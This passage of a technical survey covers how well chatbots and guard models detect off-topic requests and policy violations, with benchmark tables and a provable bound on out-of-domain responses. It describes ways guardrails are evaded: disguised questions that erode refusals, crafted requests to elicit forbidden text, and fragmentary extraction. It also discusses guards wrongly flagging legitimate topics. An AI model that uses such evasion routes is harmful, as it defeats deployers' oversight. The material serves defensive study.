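The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to generate 60 scenarios in each of nine domains, such as health, travel and banking. For each scenario, the model wrote a detailed system prompt and two on-topic conversations, then chose five places in each conversation to insert a distractor. The researchers instructed it to keep each distractor in the same general domain but outside the scenario. For instance, after a chatbot confirms a flight booking, the user asks how to get a pilot's licence. They also made a version of the dataset with Mixtral, an open model.

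They fine-tuned a 43-billion-parameter Nvidia model to answer distractors with a fixed refusal, and tested it on banking conversations, a domain they had left out of training. For a harder test, two experts wrote five distractors for each of 20 banking conversations. The table gives results for GPT-4 Turbo's distractors and the experts':

| Model | Synthetic distractors missed | Human-written distractors missed | On-topic messages refused (synthetic, human test) |
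|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 26% | 48% | 1.5%, 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18% | 62% | 2.3%, 0.5% |
| Mixtral | 53% | 95% | 1.0%, 0% |
| Nvidia 43B | 77% | 90% | 2.5%, 0.9% |
| Nvidia 43B, fine-tuned on GPT-4 Turbo's data | 1% | 25% | 0.2%, 0.5% |
| Nvidia 43B, fine-tuned on Mixtral's data | 0.2% | 5% | 2.5%, 3.3% |

These figures measure how often the chatbot itself refused, since there was no separate detector. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained phrases such as "I am sorry" or "related to the scenario". A reply that tactfully steered the user back without these phrases would count as a failure to refuse, so the figures may make the models without fine-tuning look worse than they were.

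Every model missed more of the human-written distractors than the synthetic ones, partly because the experts broke different rules. Two thirds of the synthetic distractors left the permitted topic, compared with a third of the human-written ones. The rest of the experts' distractors broke rules about the order of the conversation, its tone or forbidden subjects. The experts' distractors also had higher cosine similarity to the chatbot's previous message. In a conversation about closing a bank account, GPT-4 Turbo's distractor asked about trends in digital payments, while an expert's asked how many pending transactions the customer had. Many bank employees would consider the expert's question part of closing an account, so some of the "missed" distractors may be reasonable requests.

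Sreedhar and colleagues also tried GPT-4 Turbo as a classifier. Asking it to reason step by step about whether the last message kept to the scenario raised its recall on the human-written distractors only from 53% to 58%.

Models became easier to distract as conversations went on. In a test that placed distractors at different points in 20 conversations, GPT-4 Turbo answered 14% of those at the first turn and 19% of those at the ninth. The share rose from 22% to 86% for the Nvidia model without fine-tuning, and from 0% to 2% with fine-tuning.

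Answering one off-topic question can also make a model more likely to answer others. Lei and colleagues showed models a conversation in which they had already answered one disguised off-topic question, then asked plainly off-topic ones. For a chatbot meant to help with personnel matters, Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53%. Mistral 24B still refused 99%, so the effect depends heavily on the model. A detector that judges each message without seeing the earlier turns would not have this weakness, but it would struggle with a follow-up such as "And on Tuesday?"

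In both studies, the off-topic questions change the subject abruptly. A real conversation might move from back pain to exercise, then to gyms, then to cancelling a gym contract, with each message close in topic to the one before. The results above don't show how well any model would detect such gradual drift.

The model's internal probabilities contain some information about distractors even when it fails to refuse them. Suh, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *EnSToM*, worked with Llama 2 7B, which refused only 28% of the distractors in the banking conversations when it had nothing but written instructions. They converted the hidden states at intermediate layers into probabilities p for the next token and computed the *entropy*

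H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is low when a few tokens have most of the probability and high when it is spread over many. At layer 16, distractors tended to have lower entropy than on-topic messages. At layer 19 they tended to have higher entropy. A detector would therefore need labelled examples to determine which layer to use and in which direction to read the score.

The entropy of distractors and on-topic messages overlaps at both layers, and Suh and colleagues note that messages in the overlap can be handled wrongly. They altered the model's hidden states to push it towards refusing, and used entropy to set how strong the push was. Pushing equally hard on every message made the model refuse 80% of distractors but also 30% of on-topic messages. When the push was adjusted by entropy, the model refused 71% of distractors and about 10% of on-topic messages. Entropy therefore helps to tell the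 two groups apart, but it isn't a reliable detector on its own.

### Small classifiers and prompted language models

A deployer that doesn't want to train a classifier can describe the permitted subjects to a general language model and ask it to judge each request. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, compared the two approaches on CLINC150, with 4,500 requests of 150 permitted kinds and 1,000 requests outside them. The small classifier was RoBERTa, a model released in 2019, and the prompted model was Claude Haiku 4.5:

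| | RoBERTa, trained | Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Outside requests missed | 42% | 14% |
| Permitted requests flagged (approximate) | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Median time per request | 2.4 milliseconds | 981 milliseconds |
| Price per 1,000 requests | None (runs locally) | $0.25 |
| Labelled examples needed | 15,250 | None |

Rodrigues and Vas recommend the language model, Haiku, when catching out-of-scope requests is critical, because its recall was 86% against RoBERTa's 58%. But Haiku also raised about 15 times as many false alarms. RoBERTa flagged a request only when "out of scope" was its most probable label, and a deployer could catch more by flagging requests at a lower probability. We can't tell which model separates the requests better without comparing their recall at the same false positive rate.

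In *Beyond the Known* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024), the best trained detectors caught far more off-topic requests than an early version of ChatGPT, though prompted models have probably improved a good deal since then. When ChatGPT was given three quarters of the request types in CLINC150 as the permitted set, it caught 33% of requests of the other types, while the best trained detector caught 92%. On Banking77, a set of banking requests, ChatGPT caught 16% and the best trained detector 86%, but that detector also flagged roughly one in six permitted requests.

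ChatGPT's recall fell from 73% with five permitted types to 32% with forty. Giving it five examples of each type raised recall to 89% with five types, but made almost no difference with forty. Haiku's 86% with 150 types looks like a large advance, but the outside requests were different. Wang and colleagues used held-out types from the same collection, which are likely to be closer to the permitted ones.

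The clearest advantage of a prompted model is that it can take on a new domain immediately. When Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on half of the request types and tested it on the other half, its accuracy was zero because it had no labels for the new types. Haiku scored 94% when given the list of new types. RoBERTa's limitation applies to classifiers with a fixed set of labels. A relevance classifier like GovTech's takes the system prompt as input, so it can also handle a new chatbot without retraining, and it runs in a small fraction of the language model's time.

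The cheapest option is to have no separate detector and rely on the chatbot's own instructions. Lei and colleagues tested this with 21 chatbot roles, using exam questions as the off-topic requests:

| Model | Permitted requests refused | Plainly off-topic questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 92.1% |
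| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.7% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% | 30.3% |
| Mistral 24B | 26.9% | 0.1% |

The strongest models of 2025 would have left few plainly off-topic questions for a separate classifier to catch. However, these were exam questions, which are far from a booking assistant's domain, and GPT-5 did much worse when they were disguised.

The weaker models' results also depend on the wording of the instructions. Llama 3.3 answered 30.3% of off-topic questions, but only 1.6% when each request was followed by a sentence telling it to focus on its system prompt. Its refusal rate on permitted requests rose only from 0.4% to 1.7%. Adding the same sentence raised Gemma 3 27B's refusal rate on permitted requests from 26% to 63%.

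## How reliably do guard models find violations of a written policy?

Guard models judge whether a text breaks a policy. On common kinds of harm, such as help with fraud or violence, the best guard in a November 2026 comparison caught 93% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones, but the guard's developer built the test. Guard models are much less reliable on rules an organisation writes for itself. They also tend to flag acceptable text that shares a subject with something forbidden.

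### From policy to verdict

A guard model usually takes as input a policy, the conversation so far and the message to judge. It outputs a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with an explanation or the number of the broken rule. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* gives a typical policy. It lists nine kinds of harmful content, including weapons and malware, and exempts a "benign mention", meaning a sensitive topic raised for purposes such as education or news. It then gives six example messages with their correct labels.

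Because the verdict is itself a token, the model's probabilities also provide a score:

s = p(unsafe) / (p(unsafe) + p(safe))

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 and "safe" 0.2, the score is 0.75. Accepting whichever verdict is more probable is the same as setting a threshold of 0.5, but a deployer who can see the probabilities can choose a different one.

Guard models differ in how they get the policy. Meta and Google trained their guards, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, on examples labelled with a fixed set of harm categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is never given the policy itself and has to infer it from labelled examples. Guards such as DynaGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead take the policy as text each time they judge a message, so a deployer can change a rule without retraining them.

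The two types overlap somewhat. Llama Guard accepts custom categories and ShieldGemma accepts a written guideline, but both were trained to detect harm, which limits how well they can apply other rules.

### A rule that no harm category covers

One of the rules in DynaBench, the dataset behind DynaGuard, is "Only authorize returns for orders placed in the last 60 days." Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot on 15 May to return a lamp she ordered on 1 March, and the chatbot approves the return. This breaks the rule because the order is 75 days old.

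The response is off-policy because the order is 75 days old, but a guard with fixed harm categories has no category for this violation or for Air Canada's mistaken refunds. A guard that reads the policy could catch the violation, but only if it finds the relevant rule, picks out two dates, counts the days between them and treats approving a return as the same as authorising it. If the order date is only in the shop's database, the guard cannot determine whether the response breaks the policy.

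A guard model can also wrongly flag a reply that follows the policy. For example, a chatbot that replies "I'm sorry, we can't accept returns after 60 days" obeys the rule while using nearly all of its words.

### Fixed harm categories

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard built by the company Reflection. The guard gives each request or response a score between 0 and 1 for each of 14 harm categories, rather than checking it against a written policy. The highest category score is the overall score.

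Reflection also built the main test, which contains 3,195 requests and 4,338 responses in English. The requests range from clearly harmless through ambiguous to clearly harmful. Some of the responses came from models altered so they no longer refuse. Three language models voted on whether each response was harmful, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

The rival models received Reflection's policy in writing, except for Qwen3Guard, which has its own. The table gives each model's F1 at its default threshold, then the share of harmful texts it caught when it could flag no more than 5% of safe ones:

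| Model | F1, requests | F1, responses | Caught at 5% FPR, requests | Caught at 5% FPR, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 0.888 | 0.890 | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, prompted | 0.885 | 0.803 | 46.6% | 31.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, prompted | 0.877 | 0.813 | 51.2% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | 0.861 | 0.786 | 66.1% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 0.784 | 0.739 | 43.2% | 66.3% |
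| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.765 | 0.679 | 66.1% | 35.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 0.747 | 0.647 | 62.3% | 31.0% |
| Shieldstral 3B | 0.735 | 0.710 | 40.4% | 65.7% |

DeepSeek's F1 on requests is almost the same as Iris's. By default, it flagged 8.6% of safe requests and caught about 87% of harmful ones, but at the 5% limit on false alarms it caught fewer than half of the harmful requests. It lost nearly half of its correct detections to remove fewer than half of its false alarms. GLM, second to Iris on responses by F1, fell from catching about 92% of harmful responses to 48% at the same limit.

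This happens because models that reason before giving a verdict nearly always end up almost certain of it, so their scores cluster near 0 and 1. Suppose a guard gives a score of 0.999 to most harmful texts and also to 86 of 1,000 safe ones. No threshold can cut those 86 false alarms to 50 without also missing the harmful texts with the same score. F1 does not reveal this because it is calculated at each model's own threshold, where one model may flag twice as many safe texts as another.

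More reasoning did not reliably help. Lowering the effort setting raised the share of harmful responses Qwen3.8 caught at the 5% limit from 39.5% to 57.2%. It also improved DeepSeek's results, but worsened those of GLM and both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard.

Iris's own results also varied by category. At the same limit, it caught all 75 harmful responses about fraud but only 61% of harmful requests about chemical weapons. For a service that produces 10,000 acceptable responses a day, a 5% false positive rate means 500 false alarms a day.

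The test probably favours Iris, which learned Reflection's policy from many thousands of examples, whereas the other models had to apply it from a written description. Ovalle and colleagues also report F1 on ten public test sets. With the original labels, Shieldstral did slightly better than Iris, averaging 0.819 against 0.816 on requests and 0.853 against 0.820 on responses. The researchers then removed the texts whose labels two language models judged inconsistent with Reflection's policy, about 16% of the total. On the remaining texts, Iris matched the best general-purpose models. These comparisons used default thresholds, so they don't measure Iris's advantage at a fixed false positive rate, but they show that its lead in F1 depends on the test.

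### The same guard on different texts

A single pair of error rates can hide large differences between kinds of text. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, report results for a small Russian and English guard that gives only a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict:

| Texts judged | Who built the test | Acceptable texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Russian requests | HiveTraceLab, the guard's developer | 1.6% | 4.1% |
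| Russian responses | HiveTraceLab | 4.3% | 18.0% |
| English requests (Aegis-2.0) | Nvidia | 15.9% | 20.6% |
| English responses (Aegis-2.0) | Nvidia | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Russian responses to attempted manipulation | HiveTraceLab | 56.3% | 22.4% |

The last row comes from a set that the developers put aside until the guard was finished. The other sets all influenced decisions during development, so those results may be optimistic. The reserved set contains only 71 acceptable responses, of which the guard flagged 40 (56%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 67%). Even the lower end of that interval is more than twice the rate on any other set.

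Most of the acceptable responses in the reserved set were refusals, and the guard flagged 22 of 40, so it would have blocked them even though the chatbot had done the right thing. The other acceptable responses were harmless replies that continued a role-play. Oblakov and colleagues suggest that this narrow style was too different from the training data. That is plausible, but the result doesn't separate the effect of style from the effect of tuning on the other sets.

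Another weakness of all the response tests is that they gave the guard each reply on its own, formatted as if a user had written it. In normal use, the guard would judge the reply as the chatbot's turn in a conversation, so the rates in the table may be too high or too low for a deployed system.

Different guards can have very different error rates on the same texts. On the Russian responses in the second row, Llama Guard 3 8B flagged about 1% of acceptable responses and missed 66% of harmful ones, while Qwen3Guard 8B flagged under 1% and missed 26%. These miss rates are imprecise because there were only 61 harmful responses. Across 35 openly released guards and 19 groups of tests, the median guard had an FPR of 22.7% and an FNR of 22.2%.

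### Rules from professional domains

Most public tests use general categories of harm. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark also known as GuardSet-X, is instead based on more than 150 published policies, including financial regulators' guidance, bar association rules and companies' codes of conduct. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules from these policies. Language models with weak safety training then wrote texts that broke each rule, and rewrote them into acceptable texts on the same topic. About half of the test is therefore acceptable text that resembles a violation. The test includes statements, requests and conversations, so the results are not error rates for responses alone.

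Kang and colleagues tested 19 guards. The table gives the share of violations that some of them caught:

| Guard | Social media messages | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 82% | 86% | 74% | 84% | 55% | 90% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 85% | 77% | 64% | 65% | 50% | 86% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 78% | 76% | 56% | 52% | 33% | 90% |
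| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 55% | 61% | 66% | 23% | 29% | 76% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 49% | 49% | 49% | 19% | 8% | 70% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 30% | 1% | 2% | 13% | 23% | 52% |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 13% | 0% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |

Several guard models that did tolerably well on cybersecurity missed most violations in education and code. General safety training covers some cybersecurity harms but not rules about academic honesty. Azure Content Safety caught almost nothing outside social media, as one would expect of a service built for a few general kinds of harm.

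The recall figures make guards that flag many texts look more accurate than they are. In a test where half the texts are violations, a guard that flags everything has a recall of 100%, but a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. WildGuard caught 85% of violations in social media messages, but its F1 was only 0.76, so it must also have flagged many acceptable messages.

F1 can mislead here too. Kang and colleagues conclude that bigger guards are not always better, partly because Llama Guard 3 1B had a higher average F1 than the 8B version, 0.485 against 0.423. But a guard that flags a random share p of texts in such a test has a recall of p and a precision of one half, which gives

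F1 = p / (p + 0.5)

In finance, the 1B model had a recall of 44.6%. The formula predicts an F1 of 0.471 at that recall, and the actual F1 was 0.469. The match is nearly as close in the other domains, so the 1B model was probably doing no better than chance. The 8B model missed many violations, but in some domains its flags were much better than chance.

Newer versions of a guard cover more kinds of violation. On Instagram's rules, whose categories resemble those Meta trains on, average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first Llama Guard to 0.605 for the fourth. Most of the improvement came in categories the first version handled badly, such as misinformation. On hate speech, the fourth version did slightly worse than the third.

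Most guards also did better on conversations than on single messages in both the code and cybersecurity domains. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the extra context, so deployers may get better results by showing the guard the request and response together. Attempts at evasion lowered recall for each of the five strongest guards.

### Following a policy the guard has not seen

DynaBench tests guard models on the kind of rule in the lamp example. Hoover and colleagues, at the University of Maryland and Capital One, built its test set of 543 conversations from 12 kinds of business impact and 16 ways a guard might fail. For each conversation, a person wrote a short description of how the chatbot breaks or follows the policy, and language models helped write the dialogue. The typical policy has ten rules, and the longest has 91.

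Some cases require counting, such as a rule to connect customers to a staff member only after they have said "representative" four times. Others explicitly allow text that a safety filter might block, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting.

None of the test rules appear in DynaGuard's training data. The table compares F1 on DynaBench with average F1 on six tests of ordinary safety categories, all based on labels for chatbot responses:

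| Guard | Six safety tests | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.721 | 0.131 |
| WildGuard | 0.800 | 0.209 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.540 | 0.382 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.688 | 0.607 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 0.769 | 0.701 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 0.811 | 0.731 |

Llama Guard 3 did badly even though the researchers gave it a custom "Policy Violations" category that defined anything breaking a listed rule as unsafe. Small general-purpose models did far better, so the weakness seems to come from specialised training and not just from the difficulty of the task.

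DynaGuard's score of 0.731 is still not high. Hoover and colleagues don't report false positives and false negatives separately, but if precision and recall were equal, DynaGuard would miss 27% of violations, and 27% of its flags would be wrong.

A second experiment shows how closely a guard's ability depends on the policies in its training. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B on different data:

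| Training data | F1 on WildGuard's harm test | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.410 | 0.267 |
| Harm categories only | 0.796 | 0.333 |
| Varied written policies only | 0.680 | 0.754 |
| Both, with twice as many examples | 0.745 | 0.718 |

Training on harm categories nearly doubled F1 on the harm test but barely helped on business rules. Training on varied policies improved results on both, even though those policies contained no standard harm categories. The fourth copy did slightly worse on each test than the copy that specialised in it, so a deployer that needs to detect both kinds of violation may have to accept slightly worse performance on each.

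The policy training data and the test came from the same team, so their rules may be similar in style even though they are all different. Hoover and colleagues therefore also tried DynaGuard on IFEval, a public test of whether a model obeys instructions. When DynaGuard found that a response had broken an instruction, it explained why, and the chatbot tried again. The chatbot's accuracy rose from 57.3% with no guard to 63.8% with DynaGuard, but fell to 56.8% with Llama Guard 3. This is some evidence that DynaGuard can handle unfamiliar rules, although the experiment measures successful corrections, not error rates.

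Guard models do worse on harder policies. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests whether a guard can list every rule that a conversation breaks. Guards that accept a written policy were competitive only at the easiest of its three levels, and their performance collapsed at the other two, which involve interdependent rules and unfamiliar policy frameworks. Returns policies often have interdependent rules. If the shop's 60-day limit did not apply to faulty goods, for instance, the guard would also have to decide whether a mismatch with the curtains counts as a fault.

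### OpenAI's evaluation of gpt-oss-safeguard

gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes and reasons in writing about a policy before it gives a verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test that supplied several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected label for every policy:

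| Model | All labels correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal guard | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without guard training | 32.5% |

These figures understate accuracy on individual policies because one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. If each test text came with five policies and the errors were independent, 86% accuracy on each policy would give about 46% overall. With ten policies, the same overall result would require about 93% accuracy on each. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used or how the errors divide into false alarms and misses, so a deployer can't calculate either error rate from this test.

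The guard did better on public data. Both sizes had an F1 of 0.829 on a moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022, and about 0.79 to 0.80 on ToxicChat, where they were tested only on users' requests to an early chatbot. In Reflection's newer test, both sizes had an F1 below 0.70 on responses.

OpenAI points out that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Its reasoning also takes time. In Reflection's measurements, the smaller version wrote an average of 1,758 tokens per judgement at its highest effort setting. For some subjects, such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs smaller, faster classifiers and sends only the texts they identify as relevant to its internal guard. This saves computation, but violations that the classifiers miss never reach the guard.

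A deployer with one stable policy can also train a dedicated guard on synthetic examples. *BARRED* generates these examples from a description of the task and a few unlabelled texts, then checks them by having several language models debate them. Its motivation is that general safety guards miss task-specific rules and prompted models are inconsistent on borderline cases.

### Many rules at once

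Long policies are harder partly because there are more rules to violate and more text to search. On DynaBench, the Qwen3 model without extra training became less accurate as policies grew from one rule to more than 40. Training seems to reduce the problem. In the main test in *AdaGuard* (2026), the eight-billion-parameter version of this newer guard for user-defined policies gave the right overall verdict in 88.4% of cases with 51 to 100 rules and identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 77.2%.

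An obvious remedy is to ask about each rule separately. When Hoover and colleagues labelled their training data, they had GPT-4o do this, because general models judge best when they consider a single rule. But false alarms accumulate. If each question has a false positive rate f and the errors are independent, the rate for a policy of n rules is

FPR = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 10% and the policy has nine rules, the guard would flag 61% of acceptable texts. If f is 1% and the policy has 50 rules, it would still flag about 40%.

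Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, provides a direct comparison. Working at the software company VMware, he wrote nine rules for employees who use an AI system, covering matters such as private data and protected files. He then gathered 225 requests written by people, slightly under half of which broke a rule. The models were general-purpose ones with no guard training, and they judged requests only:

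| Model | Acceptable flagged, all rules together | Violations passed, all rules together | Acceptable flagged, one rule at a time | Violations passed, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 46% | 8% | 59% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 4% | 62% | 3% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 12% | 77% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 2% | 100% | 0% |

These rates are calculated from the published shares of all requests. Asking about one rule at a time increased false alarms for three of the four models, and Llama 3.1 8B flagged every request. When asked about all the rules together, gpt-oss-120b flagged 92% of violations but named the wrong rule in over a third of all violations, so an employee would have received a misleading explanation.

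Cisneros-Velarde also had the model first write a plan of the steps needed to fulfil the request, then judge whether the plan was associated with the forbidden action. For Llama 3.1 8B, this cut false alarms to 19% but raised misses to 70%. Its overall accuracy of 53% nearly matched the best result of the much larger gpt-oss-120b, and he cites this as a reason to consider small models. Given the 70% miss rate, a deployer worried about leaks of private data would not regard the two as equivalent.

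### Flagging the topic instead of the violation

The acceptable requests in the VMware test were designed to be hard to distinguish from violations. For example, one rule forbids users to request access to session cookies or temporary session files, while an acceptable request is to store the user's own working files temporarily and delete them after two days. A guard that has learned to associate the words "temporary" and "files" with the violation will wrongly flag this request.

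Such errors are a particular problem for specialised chatbots, because a guard may flag their legitimate subjects as harmful. A health chatbot has to discuss overdoses, and a bank's chatbot has to explain how fraud works so that customers can avoid it.

HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers tested the guard on harmful texts paired with acceptable ones from the same field, such as drugs with pharmacology. On acceptable responses, its false positive rate was 37.3% for both cybercrime and non-violent crime and 29.1% for weapons, compared with 4.3% on more general Russian responses. The developers had also included such pairs in the training data where they could, but this did not prevent the high false positive rates.

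Offensive words explain only some of the false positives. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether online comments that people had labelled harmless were toxic. Roughly half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no offensive terms. GPT-3.5 Turbo classed the comment "Yes you are." as toxic.

The researchers then asked three models to imagine who might have written each short comment and in what situation. The imagined situations involved debates, conspiracies and politics more often for comments that a model had wrongly flagged than for comments it had correctly passed. The wording of the question could have caused this difference, since a model's imagined scenario need not reflect how it reached its verdict. Putting topic cues in front of harmless comments also changed the false positive rate, which is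 better evidence that the topic itself affects the verdict.

The models in that study are now old. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer false alarms overall than the weaker models, but its errors were more strongly associated with particular topics. The average error rate can therefore fall while the problem persists for users who ask about those topics.

A written policy at least lets the deployer state the exception, as Artificial Analysis did with its "benign mention" clause. A health service could write that the chatbot may explain the symptoms of an overdose but may not recommend a dose. The deployer then has to test whether the guard applies that distinction, using acceptable and unacceptable responses on the same subject, because ordinary traffic would contain too few of these difficult cases to show whether it does.

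## Can the chance of an out-of-domain response be bounded?

The error rates reported so far come from test sets, but users can send requests that no test set contains. Emde and colleagues proved a limit that holds for every possible request, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. However, it limits the probability of each exact response separately, so a system can satisfy it and still be certain to give some out-of-domain response. Researchers still have to measure how many such responses get through, and the measured error rates are higher on answers a model generates than on answers taken from a dataset.

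### Atomic and domain certificates

Let L(y|x) be the probability that a model L gives the response y to the request x. The model has an *atomic certificate* for y at the level ε_y if

L(y|x) ≤ ε_y for every request x

The certificate must hold for every request, including strings of stray symbols and instructions to repeat a text word for word. An ordinary chatbot has no useful certificate of this kind. If a user tells it to repeat a sentence about tax fraud, it may do so with probability close to 1, so the only safe value of ε_y is 1.

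A *domain certificate* covers a whole set F of forbidden responses with a single number:

L(y|x) ≤ ε for every request x and every response y in F

Here ε is the highest atomic limit of any response in F. Nobody can list every forbidden response, so the researchers calculate ε on a finite collection of out-of-domain responses, as Emde and colleagues note. The resulting limit holds for all requests but only for the responses in that collection.

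### How VALID works

Their algorithm, VALID, combines the deployed model L with a guide model G, which the deployer trains only on in-domain text. The deployer also chooses a threshold k and a maximum number of attempts T. VALID then handles each request x as follows:

1. L generates a candidate response y.
2. The system counts the tokens in y. Call this number N.
3. It computes log₂( L(y|x) / G(y) ).
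4. If the result is at most kN, the system sends y to the user and stops.
5. Otherwise it discards y and returns to step 1, unless it has already made T attempts.
6. After T failed attempts, it replies "Abstained".

Step 4 is the likelihood-ratio test with the correction for length described earlier. Together, the steps define a new system M, which gives the response y with probability M(y|x). Emde and colleagues prove that for every request x,

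M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

Whether y passes the test in step 4 depends only on x and y, so the result is the same on every attempt. If y fails, M never returns it, so M(y|x) = 0. If y passes, rearranging the test gives L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y). The system reaches any given attempt with probability at most 1, and L then proposes y with probability L(y|x), so the probability of returning y on that attempt is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). Summing over the T attempts proves the bound.

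The earlier explanation of the length correction used two imaginary ten-token responses, one in-domain and one out-of-domain. L gives every token in both a probability of 0.1, while G gives each token 0.05 in the in-domain response and 0.01 in the other. With k = 2 and T = 1, the factor 2^(kN) is 2²⁰, or about a million.

| | G(y) | Bound | L(y given x) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ | Accepted |
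| Out-of-domain | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ | Rejected |

Suppose an attacker finds a request that makes L give the out-of-domain response with a probability of 0.9. VALID rejects the response because that probability is far above the bound. To get it accepted, the attacker has to find a request that makes L give it with a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁴, and then the user will almost certainly never see it.

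In the medical experiment described below, allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the share of medical answers wrongly rejected at most of the thresholds, while the bound became only five times higher. Extra attempts don't help if the deployer has set L to always choose the most probable token, because L then proposes the same answer each time.

### Why the guide model never sees the request

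The proof would also work if G read the request, but the bound would then contain G(y|x), which an attacker could raise. For example, a user could paste in a plan for tax fraud with an instruction to repeat it. A guide model that had learned to follow such instructions would give the plan a high probability, even if it had never seen tax advice in training.

The same thing happens in the work that inspired VALID, *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, where Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) compare a model with a "safe" model that has never had access to a copyrighted text. If a user includes the text in a request and asks the model to print it, the safe model prints it too. They consider this acceptable, since a word processor also reproduces whatever a user pastes into it. A health service might be less willing to accept screenshots of its chatbot explaining tax fraud.

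A deployer could avoid the procedure by using a small in-domain model as the chatbot, but it would perform poorly. In a toy sorting task, a model trained only on the permitted task produced valid sequences 60–67% of the time, compared with 91–93% for the general model.

### A limit on each response does not limit the total

A deployer wants to know the probability that a user gets *any* tax advice, which can be worded in a vast number of ways. Emde and colleagues say that adding up the bounds for individual responses is intractable, because the number of forbidden responses grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe the set precisely. Even if someone could add them up, the total might be 1 or more, which would put no limit on the probability.

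Suppose a request makes L write 20 tokens of tax advice, choosing among four equally likely tokens at each position. There are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible wordings, each with a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹³. Suppose G gives each of those tokens a probability of 1/16. The ratio of L's probability to G's is then 4 per token, or 2 in base-2 logarithms, so every wording just passes with k = 2. The bound on each wording is 2⁴⁰ × 16⁻²⁰, again about 9 × 10⁻¹³. The system therefore has a domain certificate of 10⁻¹² for these responses, even though it gives tax advice every time it receives this request.

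The guide model is not at fault here, because it gives all the wordings together a probability of less than one in a trillion. The problem is the factor 2^(kN). For all forbidden responses of length N taken together, the best that the proof can offer is

M(F|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(F)

where G(F) is the total probability that G gives to them. With k = 2, the factor 2^(kN) is about 10¹² for 20 tokens and 10⁶⁰ for 100 tokens.

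A threshold that does not grow with length avoids this. Vyas and colleagues prove that if a model never gives any single output more than 2^K times the probability that the safe model gives it, the same limit holds for any set of outputs. With K = 20 in the example above, the chance of getting any of the trillion wordings would be at most about one in a million. But a health answer whose log ratio is 1 per token would fail that test if it had more than 20 tokens. Emde and colleagues' correction for length makes VALID usable on long answers, but leaves no meaningful limit on the total probability. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing copyright risk, uses a single budget for the whole sequence.

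The difference matters when a deployer chooses ε. Emde and colleagues imagine a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one response from a given out-of-domain collection per year, and they recommend an ε of about 10⁻⁹. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so that limit allows any single response about 0.3 times a year. If the collection contains 1,000 responses, the limits together allow up to 315 a year. An ε of 10⁻¹² would lower the total to about 0.3, but it would still not limit responses outside the collection.

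Users can also send more than one request. Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a model can satisfy the guarantee of Vyas and colleagues and still let a user recover a protected text, a few bits at a time, through a fixed series of requests. A user of a health chatbot could similarly ask for tax advice in fragments. VALID's bound applies to each response separately and tends to be weaker for short ones.

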